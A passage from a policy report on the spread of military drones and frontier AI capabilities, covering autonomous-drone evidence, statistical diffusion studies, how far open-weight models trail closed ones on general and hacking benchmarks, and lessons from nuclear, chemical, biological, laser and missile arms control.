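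Russia also uses consumer hardware for this. Its Geran-5 drone, in service since January 2026, has a tracker built around a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, according to DroneXL (2026). Ukrainian intelligence has also found an Nvidia Jetson computer in an upgraded Shahed. Such a computer can analyse video in flight, but its presence does not prove that the drone picks its own targets. Only the software or a flight record could show whether it does, and the explosion may destroy both.

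The dispute over the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, shows how hard it is to establish whether a drone has killed people without human control. In March 2021, a United Nations panel reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used such weapons against retreating troops the previous year. The panel wrote that the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called "fire, forget and find". News organisations then reported that a drone might have killed people on its own for the first time.

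The panel, however, did not describe a particular attack in which the drone chose its victim, or say that anyone had died in one. The chief executive of the manufacturer, STM, said that the Kargu-2 attacks only after an operator presses a button. STM had a commercial reason to calm the controversy, but it had also had a reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy in its earlier advertising. The Kargu-2 was probably used in Libya, but there is no public evidence of how autonomously it operated.

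Ground robots have spread more slowly than drones. Russia tested the Uran-9, a small robotic tank, in Syria in 2018, and its operators repeatedly lost contact with it. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and aerial drones, which people controlled remotely. Most ground robots in Ukraine carry supplies or wounded soldiers. Ground robots have to cope with mud, craters and hills that block radio signals, while drones can fly over these obstacles.

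### Selling, testing and sharing weapons

Drone makers now use combat to advertise their products. The Turkish company Baykar became known worldwide after videos showed its TB2 drone destroying tanks and air defences in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. Buyers in more than 30 countries have since ordered it. In July 2025, Ukraine's government began inviting foreign companies to send new weapons for testing at the front, offering reports on their performance in return. The companies can show these results to customers, and Ukraine gets weapons it could not afford to develop.

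War also increases drone production, so there are more to sell. *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds that states are making and exporting missiles and armed drones at much higher rates than before.

Consumer companies unintentionally contribute to the spread of armed drones. The manufacturer of drones used by Islamic State had electronically blocked them from flying in Iraq and Syria before investigators contacted it, a rare example of a company limiting a weapon after selling it. The block worked only on drones that still ran the manufacturer's software, and someone who builds an FPV drone from separate parts can install flight software without such a block.

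Allies share knowledge as well as weapons. CSIS says that Iran and North Korea are gaining combat data for their own drones by observing what gets past Ukraine's air defences. According to media reports, North Korea is sending 12,000 workers to Russia's Alabuga industrial zone, though their exact role is unknown. CSIS thinks it more likely than not that North Korean drone engineers have at least visited the factory there, but bases this on the two countries' close military cooperation rather than direct evidence.

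## Statistical studies of how fast weapons and AI capabilities spread

Political scientists have compared many countries over many years to find out what separates those that got a weapon from those that never did, because accounts of individual transfers leave out the second group. Other researchers have measured how long new AI abilities take to reach models that anyone can download.

### Money and reorganisation

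According to Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), an army that wants to copy a new way of fighting must be able to pay for it and to change how it recruits, trains and operates. The financial requirement covers the price of each unit and whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Horowitz judges an organisation's ability to change partly by its age, because older organisations have more settled routines.

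Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, so few navies have adopted them. Suicide bombing costs very little but forces an armed group to change how it recruits and fights, so the theory predicts that young groups will adopt it more readily than old ones.

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli object to this use of age, arguing in an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF that a terrorist group's size is a better measure of its flexibility. The theory is weak here because money is fairly easy to count but flexibility has no agreed measure. A researcher can therefore explain almost any failure to adopt a weapon by calling the organisation rigid.

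### Which countries got armed drones

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) built the first systematic data set on the spread of drones and tested which features of a country were associated with having them. Countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, but these threats alone did not explain the pattern. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to start armed drone programmes. Technological capacity strongly predicted which countries got the most advanced models.

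In a later study, *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) distinguish between wanting armed drones and getting them. Using data from 1994 to 2019, they again find that security threats only partly explain the spread of armed drones. A country's type of government had no significant effect from 1994 to 2010, but non-democracies were significantly more likely to obtain armed drones from 2011 to 2019. Horowitz and colleagues attribute this change to China's entry into the export market.

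The result for the earlier period is weak evidence that government type made no difference then. *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann) reports that almost a dozen states had armed drones in 2016. Few states had therefore adopted them before 2011, and a statistical test on so few cases can easily miss a real effect.

The explanation for the later period is plausible because the United States sold armed drones to very few countries. Drone Wars' *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) reports that it supplied Britain in 2007 and France only in 2019. China was willing to sell to governments that the United States would have refused. Chinese exports of large armed drones then declined as Turkey took over the market. A finding about buyers from 2011 to 2019 may therefore not hold for the 2020s, when the main seller had different customers.

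Both studies are about governments. The CNAS *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from an American think tank, continues to September 2023 and covers military drones of every size. But it counts transfers, so it would not include a drone that a guerrilla group assembled from parts.

### What a blueprint leaves out

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Gilli and Gilli argue that most writers on drones overestimate how easily they spread, and question the common assumption that globalisation makes military hardware easy to get. They argue that even if advanced components were cheap and available to everyone, a country would still have to combine them into a working aircraft, which takes experienced engineers and a good deal of testing. It would then need bases, communications, intelligence analysts and crews to use it. The American Reaper, for example, can fly more than 1,000 miles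 but relies on an advanced communications network, according to CISAC's *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*.

In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare*, Gilli and Gilli (2016) conclude that drones are unlikely to redistribute military power or promote conflict between countries. Their main evidence is that rich countries with strong armed forces, including Britain, France and Germany, struggled to build or adopt advanced drones. Poorer countries should find it even harder.

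*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) extends the argument to espionage. Before the First World War, German shipyards could match Britain's new battleships within a few years. Modern weapons have far more interacting parts, so much of the knowledge needed to build them comes from the experience of large teams and isn't recorded in drawings. The article's main modern example is China's J-20 stealth fighter, which had serious problems, particularly with its engines, despite extensive spying on American aircraft programmes. China has since built the J-20 in large numbers with its own engines, so the missing experience only delayed it.

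### Whether cheap drones refute the objection

Armed groups have adopted small drones much faster than one would expect from this argument. According to Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*, the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40 between 2018 and 2023, while the number of non-state groups that had carried out at least one drone attack rose from six to 91. Better reporting may explain some of this fifteenfold rise, but is very unlikely to explain all of it.

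Much of this falls outside Gilli and Gilli's argument. A grenade-dropping quadcopter needs no airbase or satellite link, and a consumer electronics company has already done the difficult engineering. Adoption-capacity theory explains its spread well, since the drone costs little and a small group can use it without much reorganisation. The Houthis' continued need for Iranian parts fits Gilli and Gilli's claim that larger drones require an industry.

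The prediction in The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) that drones would have no sustained effect on international stability has held up poorly. It rested partly on the claim that rifle shots and off-the-shelf software could defeat the drones of the time. Both armies in Ukraine do shoot down and jam drones in large numbers, but cheap drones can be useful even when most fail. If a $500 drone hits its target one time in ten, each hit costs $5,000 on average, far less than the armoured vehicle it might destroy.

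The Shahed-136 is harder for the sceptics to explain than the quadcopter because it gives its owner long-range strikes without most of the infrastructure a Reaper needs. It doesn't return, so nobody has to land or maintain it after a mission. SIPRI finds that better guidance, engines and payloads are making such one-way drones more like short-range missiles. Still, Russia needed Iranian instructors, equipment and parts to start making Shaheds.

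Calcara, Gilli and colleagues argue in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) that drones are part of an old contest between hiding and finding, in which skilled forces with good air defences keep their advantage. A weapon can spread quickly and kill many people without making weak armies equal to strong ones.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The spread of AI capabilities is simpler to measure. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, researchers can calculate the lag, which is the time since a closed model first performed as well.

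Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests to calculate the average time by which open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They searched back from each day for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and averaged the gaps.

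To decide whether one model was significantly better than another, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the test scores and recalculated the index. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these samples. The average lag is four months by this generous standard, and six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score outright.

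Epoch AI also warns that the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Closed developers also do not release all their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, people running private tests often use outside hosting companies, and poor hosting may make open-weight models look worse than they are.

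*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, measures hacking ability directly. Testers gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The testers also gave models ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

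AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The upper figure is less certain because it rests on fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no defenders. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse on the network attack than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard | Average for January to May 2026 |
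| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 on two kinds of test |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3 on Epoch's hacking index |
| Raschka | General | Roughly 2 to 6 months | Several major models on their release dates |

Barry published his estimate, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in October 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the lag both on a model's release date and on 3 December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No open-weight model had overtaken it by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so lags measured on release dates tend to be smaller than averages over a whole period.

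These lags all vary. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind as American authorities restrict access to chips and developers make distillation harder.

### Spread through cheaper training

Even if nobody stole or published a model's weights, more groups would eventually be able to train an equally capable model, because engineers keep finding methods that need less computing power for the same result. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They point out that the same savings also let the richest developers build better models than before, so the leaders can stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

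If training costs fall by a factor of g each year, the time for them to fall from C to a smaller budget B is

years = ln(C/B) / ln(g).

For a fall from $100 million to $1 million, C/B is 100. The wait is then 4.605/1.099, or about 4.2 years, at a threefold yearly gain, and about 2.6 years at a sixfold gain.

Published estimates of g vary considerably. Hernandez and Brown, at OpenAI, found in 2020 that the computing power needed for a given level of image recognition performance had halved every 16 months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the eight-month halving time mentioned earlier for language models, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the gain had reached about fourfold a year.

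| Estimate | Yearly gain | Years from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7 | 8.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Amodei's guess | 4 | 3.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 | 2.8 |

Sixfold is a little faster than the top of Ho and colleagues' interval. Epoch AI's figures for individual models allow a rough check. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scored higher than the original GPT-4 of March 2023 with about a sixth of the estimated training computation, which implies an efficiency gain of at least 2.8 times a year. But this is one hand-picked pair, and DeepSeek may have saved computation by training on text that other models had written.

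A small group may not get the full gain. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the improvement since 2012 came from methods that save far more computing in large training runs than in small ones. Cheaper chips, however, shorten the wait. If each dollar also bought 30% more computing every year, a threefold yearly gain would become 3.9-fold and the wait would fall from 4.2 years to 3.4. The formula omits the cost of staff and failed experiments, which a newcomer also has to pay.

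### What preventing a theft is worth

Because AI capabilities spread even without theft, stopping a theft only delays their spread. The length of the delay depends partly on when the theft would have occurred. If an open-weight model catches up with a closed model five months after the closed model's release, as with Mythos Preview, a thief who takes the closed model three months after release has only a two-month lead over users of the open-weight model.

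How long protecting a model's weights delays other groups depends heavily on what other developers publish. If no one published open-weight models and the cost of training an equivalent model fell to a third each year, a group with $1 million would wait about 4.2 years to train its own version of a $100 million model, and a group with $10 million would wait about 2.1 years. Protecting the weights would then delay such groups by years instead of months. A state or large company that can afford the full training run would wait less, whether or not others published open-weight models.

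The lag also changes the value of the $30 million security upgrade in the earlier example, which cut the yearly chance of theft from 3% to 1%. The theft would cost the firm $1 billion and other people $10 billion. If the harm to others were spread evenly over five years, and an equally dangerous open-weight model would arrive after five months anyway, the theft would add only five months of that harm, or about $0.8 billion. The upgrade would then save everyone combined about $37 million a year, barely more than it costs, rather than $220 million. With a two-year lag, it would save $100 million a year.

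However, the harm is unlikely to be spread so evenly. The first months with a new hacking ability are probably the most dangerous, because defenders have not yet repaired the flaws it can find. AISI calls the lag a preparation time for this reason. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The paper's authors work for Anthropic, and finding a flaw does not ensure that every user installs the repair. But if attackers had stolen the model in April, they would have had the same tool while those defenders were still searching.

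Average lags may also understate the lag in the abilities most worth protecting. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models on offensive hacking, even though it was close to them in general ability. Stealing a leading model would therefore save a thief more time in acquiring hacking skills than the general index implies.

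## Which treaties and supplier agreements have limited the spread of weapons

Many industrial countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Inspections or export controls may have stopped some of the others, while the rest never wanted the bomb or decided it cost too much. The same uncertainty applies to every treaty against a weapon, so a small number of owners does not prove that a control works.

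### Telling a treaty's effect from lack of interest

Comparing a treaty's members with non-members can make the treaty look very successful even if it has no effect. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries want a certain weapon, and that a treaty against it changes nobody's behaviour. If 75 of the 80 uninterested countries join but only five of the interested ones do, about 6% of members will seek the weapon, compared with 75% of non-members.

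Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing members with non-members that seemed equally likely to want the weapon. They can also search archives for what leaders were planning before other governments put pressure on them. Neither method is perfect, because governments hide their interest in forbidden weapons.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how states check each other's compliance. Nearly 40% provide for no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. These counts don't show how well the agreements work, since states may comply even without inspectors. An agreement with many signatories may also change little. The convention against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, has 111 signatories,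 but the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Both Russia and Ukraine have used these weapons in their war.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 or 20 might have them by 1975. When governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in the late 1960s, it was still common to predict about 20 within ten years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

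Kennedy was warning of what might happen if governments failed to act, and some countries would have decided against nuclear weapons for their own reasons. Sweden, for instance, gave up its plans in the 1960s partly because a bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces. The treaty therefore doesn't account for the whole gap between nine and 20.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. It allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons, and all other members promise never to acquire them. In return, the five promise to work towards disarmament and to help the others with civilian nuclear technology. Argentina called this arrangement "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*.

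The treaty is one of several controls that depend on each other. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) seal containers, install cameras and check operators' records at civilian nuclear plants. A few people can assemble a bomb in a small laboratory, but making the enriched uranium or plutonium for it usually takes a large plant with detectable emissions. Inspectors and intelligence agencies therefore concentrate on the material, as Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

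Exporting countries control the equipment. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on what its members will sell and on what conditions. These controls have gaps, and Khan's network bought many parts that they did not cover. But the controls still slow a weapons programme, which gives other governments more time to find it.

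Countries protected by a nuclear-armed ally have less need for their own bomb, and building one could lose them that protection. In the mid-1970s, South Korea planned to buy a plant from France for extracting plutonium. The United States, which had troops in South Korea, threatened to reconsider the relationship, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. A senior nuclear engineer who was informing for the CIA revealed Taiwan's secret weapons programme and fled to the United States. Taiwan depended on American protection, so Washington was able to pressure it into shutting the programme down in 1988.

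### Testing the treaty and the sanctions

Six of 13 statistical studies found that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) were less likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Few countries have built nuclear weapons, so a small change in how a researcher dates one secret programme can alter the result.

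In a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for existing differences between countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and those that don't. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then paired similar cases in which one country was a member and the other was not. The estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

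This method can match countries only on what researchers can measure, which excludes a leader's private wishes. CSIS considers the study the most credible statistical answer so far because an unmeasured difference would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. A smaller difference could still exaggerate the treaty's effect, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the two percentages.

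Selection bias can make sanctions look less effective than they are, rather than more. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters seven. The other three start building and continue after sanctions are imposed. Anyone who studied only the sanctions that were imposed would count three failures and no successes.

Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions have deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when American laws made the threat of sanctions credible, but have not halted programmes already under way. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, adds that countries with civilian nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, because their plants attract monitoring and they have more to lose from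 sanctions.

A threat of sanctions is also less useful if nobody believes that complying will end the sanctions. In 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from an agreement under which Iran had limited its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. In an ISSF roundtable, a reviewer of Miller's work took this as a sign of how tempting it is for presidents to abandon commitments made by the other political party. Miller (2019) recommended making relief prompt and meaningful once a country strikes a bargain.

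### Nuclear failures

No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* That record excludes India, Israel and Pakistan, which built nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

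Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it came close to building a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War. IAEA inspectors had mostly checked the sites Iraq declared and largely missed an extensive secret programme elsewhere. In 1997, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader access, but only in countries that accept it. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, so inspections and sanctions had not satisfied them.

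Allison and Herzog worry that AI will make secret programmes easier by replacing some of the skilled people they need. Detection, by contrast, has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis. They simulate how quickly detection could lose its lead over hiding, which they measure by subtracting an index of detection ability from an index of the ability to hide. The difference starts at 20 − 50 = −30. Allison and Herzog chose the starting values themselves, so the model can compare policies but cannot predict when the lead will disappear.

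### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons completely and provides for inspections. Its members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. This is good evidence that the convention can verify disarmament, but weaker evidence that it caused the disarmament, because the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks.

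Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. International teams oversaw the removal and destruction of the chemicals Syria declared, about 1,300 tonnes. Syria evidently had undeclared chemicals or could make more, because in April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and an international investigation held the Syrian government responsible. Government forces also dropped chlorine, which no treaty can remove from circulation because water treatment plants need it.

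The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without inspections. The Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, was then expanding a secret programme through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, which prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. The Sverdlovsk leak raised suspicions in 1979, but Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

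Negotiations on adding inspections failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would expose government and company secrets without catching cheats.

Few countries appear to have built large biological arsenals. The Biological Weapons Convention may be part of the reason, but the weapons also act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because it already had nuclear weapons.

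### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. Such weapons were just reaching the market, and a Chinese company had advertised one, the ZM-87, earlier that year. No army is known to have blinded enemy troops with lasers on a large scale since then.

Armed forces give up little under the ban on blinding lasers. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, point out that it still permits dazzlers, which blind people temporarily and have a similar effect on the battlefield. The ban also defines the forbidden weapon by its purpose, so engineers can't get around it just by changing a technical detail. But outsiders may find it hard to judge a weapon's purpose. In 2018, the Pentagon said lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen, which China denied.

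### Missiles and the Condor II

In 1987, seven industrial countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal understanding among exporters that now has 35 members. Members refuse almost all sales of missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and require strict licensing for those that carry less over the same distance, according to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Uncrewed military systems*.

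The usual example of the Missile Technology Control Regime's success is the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together in the 1980s. It was designed to carry about 500 kilograms roughly 1,000 kilometres, and European companies supplied much of the technology. The United States pressed those companies' governments to stop the supply and urged the three partners to abandon the missile. Egypt withdrew in 1989. Argentina cancelled the missile in the early 1990s and joined the regime in 1993. United Nations inspectors dismantled the rest of Iraq's part after the Gulf War.

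The Condor II was stopped by several things. Argentina was suffering from hyperinflation, and its new civilian leaders wanted better relations with Washington and more control over their air force. Export controls probably slowed the project and raised its already high cost, but it is impossible to tell whether they would have ended it without the economic crisis or the war.

The Missile Technology Control Regime did less to stop countries that had another supplier. North Korea sold missiles or missile technology to Iran, Pakistan and Syria, and China, which is not a member, sold missiles to Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. Limits on German exports mattered little to a buyer that could get everything from North Korea.

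### Why inspections can make a deal harder

Agreements to limit weapons could save both sides money, but states make few of them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the risks of inspection. A state could let inspectors in to remove the fear that it is secretly cheating, but inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state can arm secretly while another watches it. Leaving out a small discount for the future, the first state keeps its promise if

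[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side notices a programme that has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off the cheater is with the weapon than after getting caught, and k is the cost of trying. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, and the cheater loses it if caught.

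If λ is 10%, G is 100, k is 1 and S is 20, cheating is worth 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9, and the deal holds only if τ, the share of unfinished programmes that the other side detects, is at least 39%. If the weapon is more valuable, so that G is 150, τ must be at least 67%. The state has to allow inspections only if spies and satellites can't reach that level.

In this model, inspections that expose cheating also reveal information that helps the other side win a war or an arms race, so there is a limit to how much openness a state can safely allow. If that limit is below the level needed to catch cheats, no deal is possible. Without this side effect, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon.

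Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, between its two wars with the United States, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use them to overthrow him. The inspectors could therefore never convince Washington that the programmes had ended for good. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies and air forces, because checking those limits would have required inspections.

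Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia want to upset the existing order, and that these opposing aims rule out meaningful arms control with the United States. In Coe and Vaynman's model, however, good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary, whatever each side wants. The Soviet Union and the United States also had opposing aims in 1972, yet that year they first agreed to limit their long-range missiles. Trachtenberg's argument is easier to defend for weapons that nobody can monitor.

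### Telling weapons from civilian goods

How much monitoring a technology needs depends partly on its characteristics. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 kinds of weapon technology, some in more than one period, by whether outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is riskier, because a visitor who checks a factory for armed drones also sees how it makes its other drones.

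| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements face few obstacles | Warships, aircraft, laser weapons: agreements avoid or restrict inspections |
| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements often need intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, satellites since 1970, drones since 2006, cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

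Nuclear plants are well suited to inspection because they are separate from most other military work. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal civilian nuclear technology, but they did not mention any danger to the country's wider defences in the discussions that Vaynman and Volpe examined. The chemical industry is connected to far more of the economy, and chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

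Missiles became easier to control as they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States would not agree to freeze missile numbers without extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, most missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still flew from large, well-known launch centres. American negotiators dropped the demand for inspections, and the two countries then reached agreements.

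Coe and Vaynman attribute the missile agreement to better spying, especially from satellites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it more to the change in the rockets, and cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that relied on visible differences between the two kinds of rocket. Both changes happened within a few years, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

Satellites became harder to control because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three rounds of American and Soviet talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. An official American report in 1984 gave both reasons in the theory, that a ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections would reveal too much. But Vaynman and Volpe already knew which weapons had treaties when they classified the technologies, so their table tests the theory less independently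 than a forecast would.

### What past agreements have in common

Scharre and Lamberth compare attempts to control weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They weigh how much states want a weapon against how horrible those states find it. They also consider whether a deal is practical, which requires a clear rule that armies can follow, a way to see whether others comply, and few enough countries that all the important ones can join.

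Complete bans have held better than rules about how to use a weapon. Early in the twentieth century, governments tried to limit submarine attacks and the bombing of cities, but these limits collapsed in wartime. Whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference. The Australia Group, through which exporters restrict materials for chemical and biological weapons, is informal but has worked.

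Scharre and Lamberth consider fear of retaliation more important than the law. Germany used poison gas in the Second World War, but not against enemies that could reply with gas, and Assad used it in Syria against people who could not. One weakness of the comparison is that they count a control as successful if states held back, without separating the agreement's effect from states' lack of interest in the weapon.

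Taken together, this research suggests five conditions that make a control more likely to work:

1. Few states or companies can supply something essential to the weapon.
2. Most states can do without it, because it is of limited use or an ally protects them.
3. The rule is clear.
4. Other states can detect cheating without learning too many unrelated secrets.
5. A cheater expects to lose something, such as trade, protection or an enemy's restraint.

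| Condition | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Blinding lasers | Long-range missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Most states can do without it | Partly, with allies | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Clear rule | Partly: fuel-making is legal | Yes | Partly: depends on purpose | Yes | Mostly |
| Cheating is detectable at a bearable cost | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly | Mostly |
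| Cheaters expect a penalty | Mostly | Partly | Rarely | Untested | Partly |
| Result | Slow spread, nine owners | Declared stocks destroyed, some later use | Few known arsenals, one vast violation | Ban has largely held | Some projects stopped, others supplied from elsewhere |

The table's entries are judgements, and the conditions come partly from the same cases, so the table cannot test the conditions. But some conditions clearly matter more for some weapons than for others. The ban on blinding lasers has held without inspections because armies gave up little by accepting it. Nuclear weapons are so valuable that controlling them has taken inspectors, suppliers, allies and threats of punishment, and four countries outside the NPT still have them.

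Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the hardest technologies to control, because outsiders would need to examine a system's inner workings to learn its purpose, which could expose other military and commercial secrets. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they possess, but then others can respond only after the harm is done. That is a serious drawback if the harm comes from a copied model that nobody can withdraw.

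Scharre and Lamberth are more hopeful about narrow bans. They agree that forbidding all military AI would be as impractical as forbidding industrial technology would have been in the nineteenth century. But governments restricted some products of industrial chemistry, such as exploding bullets and poison gas, without restricting chemistry itself.

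## Present controls on drones, chips, model weights and autonomous weapons

Most present controls on drones and AI restrict only aircraft above a certain range, chips above a certain speed or sales to certain customers. Exporters lose business wherever governments set these limits, so they press for looser ones.

### Large drones

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) are supposed to refuse almost all sales of drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, such as the American Reaper. The Turkish TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, so Turkey could belong to the regime and still sell it widely. China is not a member.

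For years the United States turned down most foreign requests for armed drones, and Jordan and the United Arab Emirates bought Chinese ones instead. According to SIPRI figures that news agencies reported in early 2023, China had delivered about 282 combat drones to 17 countries over the previous decade, while the United States had delivered 12, all to Britain and France.

American restraint in selling drones still affected the quality of what buyers got. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, after owning them for about three years. That year the Pentagon's inspector general reported that only one of Iraq's ten or more Chinese drones was fully fit for missions. A customer who turns to a less reliable supplier has a weaker air force, at least until that supplier improves.

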